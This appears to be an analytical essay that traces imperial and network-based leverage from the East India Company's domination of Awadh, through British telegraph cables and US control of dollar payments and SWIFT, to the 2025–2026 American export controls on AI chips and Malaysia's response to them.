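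Besides security for payment, Wellesley pressed Saadat Ali to disband his own soldiers and accept more Company battalions, which would add roughly 5 million rupees a year to the nawab's bill. Wellesley feared an Afghan invasion and thought the nawab's ill-disciplined soldiers would be a danger if one came. In November 1799 Saadat Ali offered to abdicate in favour of his son. Wellesley replied with a draft treaty that gave the whole country to the Company instead, and the nawab refused it. Once Saadat Ali admitted that he could not afford the larger force, Wellesley asked for land.

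Paull says the nawab had been late with only one monthly instalment, but he also quotes a letter from London that puts the arrears at 1.8 million rupees, or nearly three instalments. Wellesley therefore had some reason to worry about payment at first. He had much less by 1801, if Paull is right that the nawab had cleared the debt and then paid on time.

The Company also made payment harder. In July 1801 Saadat Ali complained that the Resident had summoned his tax collectors, told them which districts now belonged to the Company and forbidden them to advance him money. He said the Resident had then demanded the next instalment. Company troops were already in the country, and Wellesley's brother Henry told the nawab that he would lose the whole country unless he gave up half. He signed the agreement on 10 November 1801. The National Archives catalogue lists it as a cession of territory "in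 commutation of Subsidy". The ceded districts yielded nearly 1.8 times the payment fixed in 1798, and slightly more than the enlarged bill.

According to Hansard, critics in the Commons argued that this broke the treaty of 1798 twice, by reducing the nawab's army against his will and by taking half his territory. The House nevertheless resolved that Wellesley had acted from zeal for the public service. One speaker deferred to that resolution as the majority's view, but in the same speech called the nawab's treatment almost unparalleled in its injustice.

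### From ally to province

After 1801 Awadh had British territory on every side except the Nepal border. In 1860 Encyclopaedia Britannica named the surrounding districts that the English had at various times "wrested from it". No other protector could have reached Awadh, even if the treaties had let its ruler look for one.

Article 6 of the 1801 treaty required the nawab to govern his remaining lands through his own officers, for the good of his subjects, and always to follow the advice of the Company's officials. It set no penalty for failing to do so. The British had also promised to defend him against foreign enemies and his own people, and for years their troops helped his officials collect taxes. In 1834 the directors acknowledged that the alliance had protected tyranny and left the oppressed no hope of resisting it. British protection kept the ruler in power and so helped produce the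 misgovernment for which the Company later removed him.

Contemporaries disputed how bad that misgovernment was. Successive Residents reported murder, extortion and private war across the countryside, and even officials who disliked annexation concluded that the British had to intervene. But in the 1858 parliamentary debate on the causes of the Indian rebellion, recorded in Hansard, the MP Henry Baillie quoted Frederick Halliday, a senior British official in India, who had written that nobody alleged that justice was worse in Awadh than in the Company's own districts.

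By the time of the final step, the Company owed money to Awadh, so debt does not explain that step. The Company had borrowed about £2 million for its war with Nepal in 1814–16 and repaid half with a strip of unhealthy land taken from the Nepalese. In 1819 it encouraged the nawab to call himself king, which separated him from the Mughal emperor, his nominal overlord. Lord Ellenborough, a former governor-general, told the Lords in April 1856 that the British debt to Awadh stood at £2.5 million, according to Hansard. He recalled borrowing from several princes during the Afghan war and repaying the others within weeks of the army's return, but leaving Awadh's loan to his successors. Awadh could hardly press for repayment while surrounded by the Company's troops.

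The ruler also had to deal with British authorities in India and London that did not always agree. In 1837 Lord Auckland, the governor-general, obtained a new treaty from the king of Awadh, whom the British had just helped to the throne. It allowed British officers to take over misgoverned districts, with any surplus revenue going to the king, and charged him 1.6 million rupees a year for a new force. London disallowed the treaty, objecting that Awadh had already paid for its defence with half its land. Auckland told the king that he need not pay for the force but did not tell him that the treaty was void, and officials later printed it in a collection of treaties still in effect. In 1856 the government's spokesman told the House of Lords that London had never ratified any part of the treaty, but Lord Broughton, who had headed the Board of Control in 1837, remembered cancelling only the payment.

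The confusion mattered because the 1837 terms would have given the king the surplus revenue. William Sleeman, Resident until 1854, had urged the governor-general, Lord Dalhousie, to take over the administration and leave the money to Awadh's people and royal family. Dalhousie decided to take the revenue too. Unlike Wellesley, he asked London first, and the directors, the Board of Control and the cabinet all consented. The minister responsible, Robert Vernon Smith, told the Commons in 1858 that the Crown and the Company had been equally responsible for annexations in India. He said the governor-general had typically acted first and both had then supported him.

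On 4 February 1856 the new Resident, James Outram, handed King Wajid Ali Shah of Awadh a treaty that would transfer his government to the Company. The king had already disarmed his palace guard. He replied that treaties were made between equals, and refused to sign or to accept the pension he was offered. Outram then annexed Awadh by proclamation. The king sent his mother, brother and son to London to appeal, but they failed.

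### How far Awadh was typical

In Watson's terms, Awadh went from independence to dominion and then to empire. Under Doyle's test, which depends on who effectively controls policy, the relationship probably counts as empire from 1801, more than half a century before annexation. Company control grew unevenly. It fell in 1787, and several of its sharpest increases followed a death in the ruling family, when the next ruler needed British backing. From the late 1830s, wars in Afghanistan, Sindh and Punjab kept the Company too busy to carry out its threats.

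Other states went through the early stages without reaching the last. Hyderabad also struggled to pay for troops under British command, and in 1853 it gave up the administration of several districts. Its ruler, the Nizam, remained their legal sovereign and was entitled to their surplus revenue. After conquering Mysore in 1799, Wellesley restored the old dynasty to part of the state and tied the dynasty to the Company by treaty. Nearly half the subcontinent still had nominally independent monarchs when Company rule ended.

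Annexation could also do the Company more harm than good. Sir Henry Lawrence, a senior British administrator, estimated that the king of Awadh had employed 59,000 soldiers and his nobles and officials at least as many again. At most a fifth of them found work under the new government, and many had relatives in the Company's army. When that army mutinied in 1857, Awadh became a centre of the rebellion. Baillie blamed the annexation for the whole rising, while Vernon Smith pointed out that the mutiny had begun elsewhere and reached Awadh about a month later. In 1858 the Crown took over the Company's powers in India and renounced further annexations.

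*Empire of Influence* (Wilkinson 2023) dates the decisive change in the princely states to between 1798 and 1818, earlier than the rebellion of 1857, which histories usually treat as the turning point. The British authorities at first repudiated Wellesley's ambitions, but Residents who had risen under him continued his approach. By 1818, in Wilkinson's account, nobody seriously disputed the Company's right to intervene in allied kingdoms, although how far it should intervene was never settled. In 1929, British officials were still citing precedents from those twenty years to justify their powers over the remaining princes.

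## Undersea cables and dollar payments: earlier control without territory

The East India Company controlled Awadh with troops stationed inside the kingdom. Later in the nineteenth century, Britain also gained power over countries that it did not rule and where it had no troops, because their telegrams travelled through British cables. The United States has since gained similar power over other countries through international payments.

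### Britain's telegraph cables

Before 1907 every telegram between continents went by submarine cable. In 1908 British firms owned 56.2 per cent of the world's cable network, American firms 19.5 per cent and French firms 9.4 per cent, according to the historian Daniel Headrick's *Radio Versus Cable*. Two American firms owned the busiest cables, those across the Atlantic, so the British share overstates Britain's commercial position. It also understates Britain's political position, because many foreign cables passed through Britain or its colonies. The dominant British cable group also controlled the Danish firm that ran the land lines across Russia to China.

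Britain could therefore read, censor or ban other countries' telegrams, and it first did so during the Boer War of 1899–1902. France and Germany tried to build their own cable networks. Headrick calls the attempt hopeless, because cables were too expensive and British ships could cut them in a war.

Within hours of declaring war on Germany on 4 August 1914, Britain sent out the cable ship *Alert* to cut the German cables in the English Channel. Germany then had to send its overseas messages by routes Britain could monitor, either by radio, which anyone could pick up, or over neutral countries' cables, many of which touched British soil. In January 1917 the German foreign secretary, Arthur Zimmermann, used an American diplomatic cable to offer Mexico an alliance against the United States. The cable route ran through Britain, where codebreakers read the telegram. Its publication helped bring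 the United States into the war.

### Radio as a way round the cables

Germany began building a giant radio station near Berlin in 1906 to reach North America and its African colonies. After the First World War, France, which had few cables, invested heavily in radio to bypass the British network. By 1923 it had 3,150 kilowatts of long-distance transmitting power, compared with 700 in the whole British Empire. But bypassing the cables with early radio was expensive. A pair of transatlantic stations cost up to $4 million, more than half the price of a cable.

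Guglielmo Marconi tested shortwave radio across the world in 1924. A shortwave transmitter cost a twentieth as much as an older radio station of the same reach and used a fiftieth of the electricity. The British Post Office's shortwave service charged fourpence a word to Australia, a twelfth of the cable rate, and within six months it had taken 65 per cent of the cable traffic to India and Australia. The main British cable group announced that it would close.

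The government instead merged Britain's overseas cable and radio businesses so that income from radio would pay for the cables. Radio had made Britain's rivals harder to cut off, but it was easy to overhear, so the government wanted to keep the cables. In the Second World War, Headrick writes, Britain's cable messages to the United States and the empire stayed secret, while the Allies regularly broke into German and Japanese radio traffic.

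### How a dollar payment crosses borders

Few central banks let foreign banks without a local branch join their domestic payment systems. A bank that wants to pay in another country's currency therefore usually keeps an account with a bank there, called its correspondent. Cipriani, Goldberg and La Spada (2023), in *Financial Sanctions, SWIFT, and the Architecture of the International Payment System*, set out how this works. Suppose that a Turkish importer owes an Indian exporter $1 million:

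1. The importer tells its bank in Istanbul to pay, and the bank deducts the money from the importer's account.
2. The Istanbul bank sends a message to the New York bank where it keeps its dollars, asking it to pay the Indian bank's correspondent, which is also in New York.
3. The first New York bank takes $1 million off the Istanbul bank's balance and pays the second through the American domestic payment system.
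4. The second New York bank adds the money to the Indian bank's account and sends a message to confirm it.
5. The Indian bank credits the exporter.

Neither company is American, but the transfer takes place under American law. The messages in steps 2 and 4 normally travel over SWIFT, the Society for Worldwide Interbank Financial Telecommunication, a cooperative based in Belgium. SWIFT provides a secure network and the standard formats that let one bank's computers read another's instructions, but it holds no money.

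A bank can therefore lose access at two points. If it loses SWIFT, it still has its dollars but must find another way to send instructions that its correspondents will trust. Losing its New York correspondents leaves it with no ordinary way to pay in dollars, even if it can still send instructions. American law governs the correspondent accounts, while Belgian and EU law bind SWIFT.

Banks sometimes cut off other banks without a government order. American and other authorities can hold a correspondent bank liable when the banks it serves break money-laundering rules, and checking on a bank in a small or risky country may cost more than the business earns. The number of active correspondent banks fell by about 22 per cent between 2011 and 2019, even as the value of cross-border payments grew. A research summary from the Becker Friedman Institute describes how disruption from sanctions can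 also spread through correspondent relationships to banks that nobody targeted.

### How networks come to have hubs

SWIFT was created to avoid dependence on an American company. In the early 1970s the New York bank now called Citibank developed its own messaging system and pressed its correspondent banks to adopt it. European banks feared an American monopoly, and in 1973 a group of 239 banks from 15 countries founded SWIFT as a shared alternative. By 2020 more than 11,000 institutions in over 200 countries were using it, and it had no major competitor.

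Farrell and Newman (2019) explain in *Weaponized Interdependence* how such hubs form without anyone planning them. Newcomers to a network tend to connect to its best-connected members, because a service is worth more when more people use it. A hub also saves effort, since linking 11,000 institutions directly to one another would take about 60 million links, while linking each to a central network takes only 11,000. Once a hub exists, even a rival with a better service has to persuade many users to move at the same time. Regulation can also increase dependence on a hub. In 1997 the European Commission found that SWIFT held a monopoly and required it to open its membership, so still more institutions came to depend on it.

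A state can use a hub in two ways. If it has access to the hub, it can see what passes through, which Farrell and Newman call the *panopticon effect*, after Jeremy Bentham's design for a building in which a few people can watch everyone else. It can also limit or penalise other parties' use of the hub, which they call the *chokepoint effect*.

A state needs two things to use either effect: physical or legal jurisdiction over the hub, and suitable institutions at home, such as an agency with the legal power to demand records or to forbid a company from serving someone. States that share jurisdiction over a hub may have to act together. Some markets have no hub to control. Oil has so many sellers that no state can block the whole trade at a single point.

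Farrell and Newman give the internet as an example of a network that the United States used for surveillance but rarely for exclusion. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, its intelligence agencies collected vast amounts of data from American technology companies and from cables and exchanges in the United States, but the government rarely told those companies to shut foreigners out. Farrell and Newman attribute this partly to a lack of suitable legal powers and partly to a belief that an open internet served American interests. We therefore cannot tell from this case how much the missing powers mattered, because a government that did not want to exclude people had little reason to acquire them.

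### From reading messages to excluding banks

In 1992 an intergovernmental body that fights money laundering asked SWIFT for access to its records. SWIFT refused, arguing that it only carried messages, like a telephone company. After September 2001 the US Treasury issued subpoenas to SWIFT's data centre in Virginia, which kept a copy of its records. At first SWIFT handed over every message from a given period, but later requests covered only particular dates and countries.

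The programme stayed secret until newspapers revealed it in 2006. European authorities objected that it exposed their citizens' data, and SWIFT reorganised its system so that messages within Europe no longer passed through the American centre. The United States then had to negotiate with the EU for the data. According to Farrell and Newman, European governments agreed because the United States shared what it found.

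Exclusion came later, and SWIFT resisted it too. In 2004 it refused to disconnect banks owned by Myanmar's military rulers because no EU law required it to. In February 2012 a US Senate committee approved language that would have allowed sanctions on SWIFT if it kept serving Iranian banks. The next month the EU, which had its own worries about Iran's nuclear programme, forbade SWIFT to serve the Iranian banks on its sanctions list, including the central bank, and SWIFT complied.

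The Iranian banks rejoined the network in 2016, after Iran agreed to limit its nuclear programme. When the United States left that agreement in 2018, it gave SWIFT six months to disconnect the banks again or face American sanctions. The EU still supported the agreement, and its law did not require SWIFT to disconnect them. SWIFT did so anyway, citing the stability of the global financial system.

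This episode fits awkwardly with Farrell and Newman's first condition. They argue that in 2012 Washington might have struggled to act against united European opposition, because SWIFT was based in Europe. In 2018 Washington succeeded without Europe's agreement, probably because banks own SWIFT and most large banks need dollars. American control of the dollar accounts made up for a lack of legal authority over SWIFT's messages.

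Threats against third parties have since gone further. *Russian analyst warns US financial threats against Iran's partners risk dollar* (bne IntelliNews, August 2026) reported that President Trump had threatened penalties on any country that gave Iran an economic lifeline.

After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the EU and its allies agreed on a narrower exclusion. SWIFT disconnected seven Russian banks on 12 March 2022 and three more in June, including Sberbank, the country's largest. Gazprombank, which handled payments for Russian gas, kept its access, so European countries could go on buying the gas they needed.

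### What exclusion did to trade

The effect of the 2012 disconnection alone is hard to measure because an EU embargo on Iranian oil began the same year. Hinz (2017), in *The Cost of Sanctions*, used trade before 2012 to predict what trade would have been without the new measures. Iran's exports were 16 per cent lower than predicted, and France's exports to Iran were 68 per cent lower.

Estimates of the wider cost differ greatly. Majd (2018) puts it at about $60 billion a year between 2012 and 2015, or roughly 14 per cent of what Iran's GDP would otherwise have been. Felbermayr, Syropoulos and colleagues (2019), in *On the Effects of Sanctions on Trade and Welfare*, calculate that lifting the sanctions would raise Iranian income per head by about 4.2 per cent, counting only losses that work through trade. They also found that Iran's trade with China and Turkey did not fall significantly, and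 that some trade with the United Arab Emirates rose, possibly because traders used it to evade the sanctions.

Felbermayr and colleagues found that the financial sanctions in their database, which goes back to 1950, had no significant average effect on trade. But most of those sanctions did not target the payment system. Those against South Africa in the 1980s, for example, mainly restricted investment and loans, and Cipriani and colleagues cite an estimate that the measures cost the country less than 0.25 per cent of its national product a year.

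The evidence on Russia is more detailed. Jiao and Wei, in *Financial Sanctions and Russian Trade*, use records of individual trade transactions, including the bank that handled each one. They compare the sanctioned banks' business with that of other banks, and treat Western banks' departure from Russia as a separate event.

| Event | Change in imports from the West | Change in exports to the West |
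|---|---|---|
| First SWIFT exclusions, March 2022 | −24.2% | −18.9% |
| Second SWIFT exclusions, June 2022 | −36.7% | −17.3% |
| Withdrawal of Western banks | −48.8% | −22.5% |

These falls are in the trade that the affected banks handled. Russia's total trade fell by less, because companies could switch banks and because the ten excluded banks had handled only about a third of Russian exports and a quarter of imports by value in 2016. The largest effect came from Western banks leaving, which governments had generally not ordered. The banks left because of the risk, pressure from customers and shareholders, or their executives' moral judgement.

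Financial measures also affected trade that export bans had diverted to non-Western countries. When the EU and the United States both restricted exports of a product to Russia, Russian imports of it from non-Western countries rose by about 34 per cent. The first SWIFT exclusions reduced imports from those countries by about 9 per cent, and the withdrawal of Western banks reduced them by almost 30 per cent, but the second SWIFT round had no clear effect. Jiao and Wei found that traders got round the restrictions partly by using other currencies, especially the Chinese renminbi, but found no significant shift to barter.

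Drott, Goldbach and Nitsch (2024), in *The Effects of Sanctions on Russian Banks in TARGET2 Transactions Data*, found that EU sanctions substantially reduced euro transactions with sanctioned Russian bank accounts. Russia's total export revenue still stayed high for a time. An analysis on interest.co.nz attributes much of that to the surge in oil prices, not to Russia's own replacement for SWIFT.

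### Objections to the hub theory

Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye expected global networks to develop several competing hubs, and thought imbalances would shrink as the missing connections filled in. Farrell and Newman reply that growth tends to favour whoever already has the most connections. The internet's designers wanted a network without a centre, yet its traffic came to depend on a few cables, exchanges and data centres. In a later chapter, *Weaponized Interdependence and Networked Coercion*, Farrell and Newman (2021) add that scholars had tended to see such networks as a source of efficiency and paid less attention to control. They claim only that hubs resist change in the short to medium term, so Keohane and Nye may still be right in the end. Britain had lost its predominance in world communications by 1923.

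Farrell and Newman argue that the size of the US market alone does not explain this power, because if the United States could close only its own market, its targets would trade with someone else. Jiao and Wei's results partly support this argument. Bans on goods shifted Russian trade to non-Western countries. The loss of Western banks disrupted even that trade, but the SWIFT exclusions affected it much less.

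A more serious difficulty is that sanctions can hurt a country more easily than they can change its policy. Felbermayr and colleagues report that a leading study judged 34 per cent of sanctions cases successful, while a critic who re-examined them accepted only about 4 per cent. Farrell and Newman can cite Iran, which made the return of its banks to SWIFT a priority in the talks that led to the 2015 agreement, but Iran was also facing an oil embargo and a united coalition. Russia did not withdraw from Ukraine after the sanctions of 2022. Itskhoki and Ribakova (2024) conclude that the effect of sanctions depends on the target's size and its links to the world economy, the unity of the coalition, enforcement, and the cost to those who impose them. Of these factors, control of a hub mainly helps with enforcement.

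The theory also explains more about which states can use a hub than about when they will. In *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence* (Drezner, Farrell and Newman, 2020), Michael Mastanduno examines the role of national security in the decision to use one, and Stacie Goddard examines how interdependence can give leverage to states that want to overturn the existing order.

### Four grades of network control

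| Grade | Example | What the holder needs | What the affected party can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observation | American subpoenas for SWIFT records after 2001 | Access to the hub and a right to demand records | Encrypt its messages, or move them to another jurisdiction |
| Selective exclusion | Ten Russian banks in 2022 | Authority over the hub and a way to identify users | Work through a user that still has access |
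| Full exclusion | Germany's cables in 1914; North Korea's banks in 2017 | The same, and a willingness to give up all the target's traffic | Build or borrow another network |
| Penalties on third parties | The threat to SWIFT in 2018 | Something the third party needs more than the target's business | Comply, or do without the holder |

These grades rank what the holder of a network does, whereas Watson's bands rank relationships by the decisions a weaker state has lost. A state may be subjected to any of these grades and still make all its own decisions. A holder also does not have to go through the grades in order. In 2018, for example, the United States used a threat against a third party to obtain a selective exclusion.

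Blocking an opponent's traffic can also weaken surveillance, because a state cannot read messages that no longer pass through its hub. It therefore has a reason to leave some of that traffic alone. Surveillance can also stay secret, and a country that does not know it is being watched has no reason to look for another network.

### The search for substitutes

A threat alone can make a country look for a substitute. In 2014, after Russia annexed Crimea, the European Parliament urged governments to exclude Russia from SWIFT. The governments did not do so, but Russia built its own messaging system, SPFS, that year. By 2021 SPFS carried about a fifth of Russia's domestic transfers, though few foreign banks had joined. China started its Cross-Border Interbank Payment System, CIPS, in 2015, mainly to encourage international use of the renminbi. By January 2022 CIPS had 1,280 participants in 103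 countries, but its payment volume was about 0.3 per cent of SWIFT's, and most of its transactions still used SWIFT messages.

These systems are little used, but Cipriani and colleagues suggest that Russia and China may simply want experience and a backup in case they lose access. SWIFT's message standards are public, so a new system can use the same formats, which makes it easier for banks to switch. Finding a currency that trading partners will accept is harder. Russia has increasingly used the renminbi, which reduces its exposure to Washington but increases its exposure to Beijing.

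The political scientist Daniel Drezner has argued that allies pose a greater threat to American financial power than rivals do. European states already have authority over some hubs and might be able to build others. In 2019 France, Germany and Britain set up INSTEX, a clearing house that offset European and Iranian companies' debts against each other so that little money had to cross the border. Its first transaction, for medical equipment, came in March 2020. Hardly any business followed, and its owners closed it in 2023. INSTEX could arrange payment for a European company's exports to Iran, but it could not protect that company from losing its American customers and banks.

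## American chip licences and the ranking of countries

Washington can stop a dollar payment because it passes through a bank in New York, but most advanced AI chips sold abroad never enter the United States. American companies design them and TSMC makes them in Taiwan. The United States controls them through the foreign direct product rule, which applies its export controls to certain goods made abroad with American technology. Anyone who ships such a chip, or later passes it on, may need a licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US Commerce Department's export control agency.

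How much a licence requirement restricts a country depends on how officials review applications. They can presume approval, presume denial, or decide case by case. The Bureau can rank countries by which of these standards it applies to them, and by whether it requires a licence at all.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

The ranking grew out of controls on China. The United States restricted sales of advanced chips to China in October 2022, and a year later it required licences for sales to some forty countries, including Vietnam, Kazakhstan and the Gulf states. According to Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules Modifying And Reinforcing The Restrictions* (2023), officials would presume approval for many of them, but denial for China and other countries under American arms embargoes. The restrictions also depended on ownership, so a company with a Chinese parent faced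 them wherever it operated.

In January 2025, in its last days in office, the Biden administration extended the licence requirement to the whole world. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, sorted countries into three groups.

| Group | Members | Access to advanced chips |
|---|---|---|
| Favoured partners | The United States and 18 others, including Britain, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and ten EU members | No individual licence |
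| Middle group | Most other countries | Presumption of approval, up to a national cap |
| Restricted countries | China, Macau, Russia and others under American arms embargoes | Presumption of denial |

The groups did not follow existing alliances. Poland, a NATO member, fell into the middle group along with sixteen other EU states and Israel. Because EU states were split between groups, companies in the EU's single market would have had different access to chips depending on where they built.

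The White House put the cap at the equivalent of about 50,000 advanced processors per country, and offered to double it for governments that signed agreements on export controls and technology security. Small orders needed no licence. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) gives the limit on these orders as 26.9 million units of total processing performance (TPP), the Bureau's measure of computing power, per buyer per year. That was roughly 1,700 advanced processors.

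A company from a favoured country could also get a single authorisation to build data centres almost anywhere, provided it kept at least 75 per cent of its controlled chips within the favoured group and put no more than 7 per cent in any one country outside it. The regulation, reproduced on the website CustomsMobile, also required such a company to give the Bureau 60 days' notice before moving chips between countries or building in a new one. Companies from the middle group could apply for a narrower authorisation, limited to named places and a set scale. A middle-group country's supply would therefore have depended partly on how American cloud companies used their quotas. The rule also required a licence to export the weights (trained parameters) of the most powerful closed models. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025) puts the threshold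 at 10^26 computing operations in training.

In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes protests at the time from industry and American allies. The Bureau itself said the rule would have damaged relations with dozens of countries by downgrading them to second-tier status. The caps never applied to any country, so we do not know how much cooperation they would have secured.

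### The rule of November 2026

Chinese companies that could not buy the best American chips were renting them. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of advanced AI chips after American controls cut sales to China, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). Data centres in those countries could sell computing time to Chinese customers without sending them any hardware, and the American rules did not clearly forbid it.

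The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November 2026. It formally rescinded the Diffusion Rule, including its control on model weights, and introduced a control on renting access to chips. A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre outside the United States if it knows that the data centre provides, or will provide, more than 12 million units of "aggregate TPP" to companies from restricted countries. The restricted countries are Macau and 24 countries under American arms embargoes, including China, Russia and Iran. A company counts as being from one of them if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered there. Officials review licence applications case by case.

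TPP is the number of operations a chip can perform each second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100 performs about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. Dividing 12 million by 15,832 gives 757.96, so the 758th H100 crosses the threshold.

| Hardware | TPP of each unit | Units needed to exceed 12 million |
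|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |
| Rack of 72 Nvidia B300s | 3,888,000 | 4 |

The new threshold is less than half the Diffusion Rule's allowance for small orders, but that allowance counted what one buyer received in a year, while the threshold counts the computing power that restricted companies can use at one time. Current chips are fast enough that four racks reach the new threshold.

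Suppose the operator of a data centre in Frankfurt owns 10,000 H100s and rents 800 of them to the European subsidiary of a Chinese company. Those 800 have an aggregate TPP of about 12.7 million, so a supplier that knows of the arrangement needs a licence before it ships the operator any more chips. An operator that bought its chips for other customers and later began renting to the subsidiary would need a licence too, because the Bureau treats the change of use as a transfer even if the chips don't move or change hands.

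Splitting the 800 chips between two sites would not help if the sites share work over a network, because the Bureau counts "linked data centres" together. But Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) finds it unclear whether operators must add up the chips rented by separate customers. Two unrelated Chinese companies renting 500 H100s each would exceed the threshold only if their chips were counted together.

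The Bureau expects suppliers to find out who a data centre's customers are by collecting the data centre's own checks on them, including whether anyone in a restricted country owns or controls them. If the data centre refuses or cannot provide enough information, the Bureau presumes that the supplier knew of a prohibited use unless the supplier resolves the doubt before shipping. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that the checks may have to go beyond ownership and control, because the rule also covers a customer from an unrestricted country that trains models for a Chinese company or provides models to one.

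This gives Washington both powers that Farrell and Newman described in payment networks, to cut others off and to collect information about them. The threat of exclusion makes data centres create customer records, which the Bureau can then ask suppliers to hand over. Banks' messages already passed through SWIFT when the US Treasury asked for them, but many data-centre operators never had the records the Bureau now wants.

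A data centre that was already providing a "significant volume" of computing power to restricted companies had 90 days to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer gives the deadline as 17 February 2027 and stresses that filing an application by then is not enough. Systems that only recommend products or content, such as those of online shops and social media companies, are exempt if the supplier reports the arrangement.

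The Bureau also claims that some of this renting was already illegal. It says the 2023 controls always covered chips supplied to a data centre where a restricted company used more than half the computing power, and it has invited companies that broke this requirement to report themselves. Morrison Foerster call the Bureau's claims about past deployments "contestable". Even so, an operator that needs a licence by February must apply to an agency that may already consider its business unlawful.

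### Five countries under suspicion

The same rule introduced a separate licence requirement for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whoever the data centre's customers are. Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026) counts about 45 countries that now need licences regardless of the end user, up from about 40. The Bureau cites a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion", meaning that chips sent there might reach users who cannot legally have them under American law. The Secretary of Commerce can add countries after consulting either the Secretary of State or the national security adviser.

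A recipient does not need a licence if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States, although the supplier must file monthly reports. An American cloud company in Johor, Malaysia's main data-centre region, can therefore keep buying chips while a Malaysian rival there waits for permission. This favours operators over which the American government already has legal authority.

According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), officials reviewing an application consider how well the country's own export controls work and how far its government cooperates with the Bureau on enforcement, as well as American national security and foreign policy. A Thai company's chances therefore depend partly on the Thai government's conduct, which gives that government a reason to do what Washington asks.

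The Bureau has also threatened governments directly. Countries that "tolerate evasion" may face import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower status under American export controls. Import restrictions could hurt exporters that have nothing to do with chips. Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger consider joint threats of this kind the source of a dominant country's power.

### The United Arab Emirates

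The United Arab Emirates (UAE) has received much better terms. In May 2025 it promised the United States stronger protection against chip diversion and investment in American data centres at least as large and powerful as those in the UAE. In July 2026 the Bureau changed its country groups in the UAE's favour. Most chip shipments there still need a licence, but officials presume approval, and shipments need no licence if the recipient and every end user are on an approved list.

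The 2023 rule had already given the Gulf states a presumption of approval, so the approved list was the larger gain. The list also lets the United States favour particular companies in the UAE without treating the whole country as a close ally. It is unclear how much of the July change was a reward for the promises of 2025. Those promises show that a country with money and energy can offer the supplier something in return, whereas Malaysia is mainly offering compliance.

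Legal 500 adds that the UAE's privileges do not override the new control on data centres. An approved company in Abu Dhabi still needs a licence to provide Chinese customers with computing power above the threshold.

### Selling to China

In January 2026, ten months before it restricted renting, the United States made it easier for China to buy some American chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. Nvidia's H200 qualifies, as does AMD's MI325X, narrowly, with a TPP of 20,919, but Nvidia's much faster B200 does not.

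The conditions protect American buyers as well as American security. Production for China must not take factory capacity away from similar or better chips for users in the United States. The Chinese recipient must show adequate security procedures, and an independent laboratory in the United States must test the chip's performance. The Bureau of Industry and Security said the change was necessary to secure the national security benefits of American leadership in AI.

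The resulting order of countries is less tidy than the Diffusion Rule's three groups.

| Destination | Does a shipment of advanced chips need a licence? | How officials review it |
|---|---|---|
| Germany, Japan and most other allies | Only if the data centre serves restricted companies above the threshold | Case by case |
| UAE | Yes, except for companies on the approved list | Presumption of approval |
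| Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Brazil | Yes, except for recipients with an American headquarters or parent | Case by case |
| China, for chips up to about the level of the H200 | Yes | Case by case, with conditions |
| China, for faster chips | Yes | Presumption of denial |

A Singaporean company that wants B300s and a Chinese company that wants H200s now face the same nominal standard of review, though for very different chips. The new control is also more lenient on renting than on buying. A Chinese company that asks to import B200s faces a presumption of denial, but if it wants to rent 400 of them in Frankfurt, officials will consider the data centre's application case by case. They have not said what would lead them to approve it.

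President Trump defended continued sales on the day the Bureau released the November rule. CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access* quotes him as saying that "selling the other chips is a good thing", meaning those below the most advanced level. A reasonable argument for this is that a Chinese company that builds its systems around Nvidia's chips and software has more to lose from a later cut-off than one that has already moved to Huawei. But every chip sold also adds to the computing power that the controls are meant to limit, so the United States cannot fully pursue both that limit and Chinese dependence on its chips.

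### What Malaysia did

Malaysia is the best available test of how much leverage the new rule gives the United States. It had attracted nearly $100 billion of data-centre investment since 2021, according to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules*, and data centres and cloud services made up more than a third of the investment it approved in the first nine months of 2026.

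Two days after Washington released the rule, Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said that data centres should comply with it and promised to inform all 117 approved projects once Washington had communicated its requirements. A week later the second finance minister, Amir Hamzah Azizan, said of such rules, "We will comply". The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls* also reports a pledge to tell data centres not to host or serve companies on a US blacklist.

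Malaysia is also changing its own law. It had already tightened its rules on the export and transit of American AI chips, and it plans to make data centres disclose how many processors they import. The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026) reports that the disclosure will cover only processors subject to American export controls. Officials in Washington could then change the scope of a Malaysian statute by changing their list. However, Johari announced the disclosure plan on 12 November, four days before the rule came out, so the rule cannot have been its only cause. Malaysia also wants investors to see it as a trustworthy place to build.

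Malaysia was slower to comply than to say it would. It had not yet sent operators an official notice because it was still asking Washington what the rule required. The ministry lacked details of the data centres' Chinese customers. Operators had never had to disclose these details, which confidentiality agreements often protect. Some operators provide only the building and power and may not know who uses the machines. The government also disputed the nationality of one of three blacklisted companies that Washington had called Malaysian. Johari asked for shipping documents before he would accept that tenants had re-exported chips. The disclosure bill may not reach parliament until 2027.

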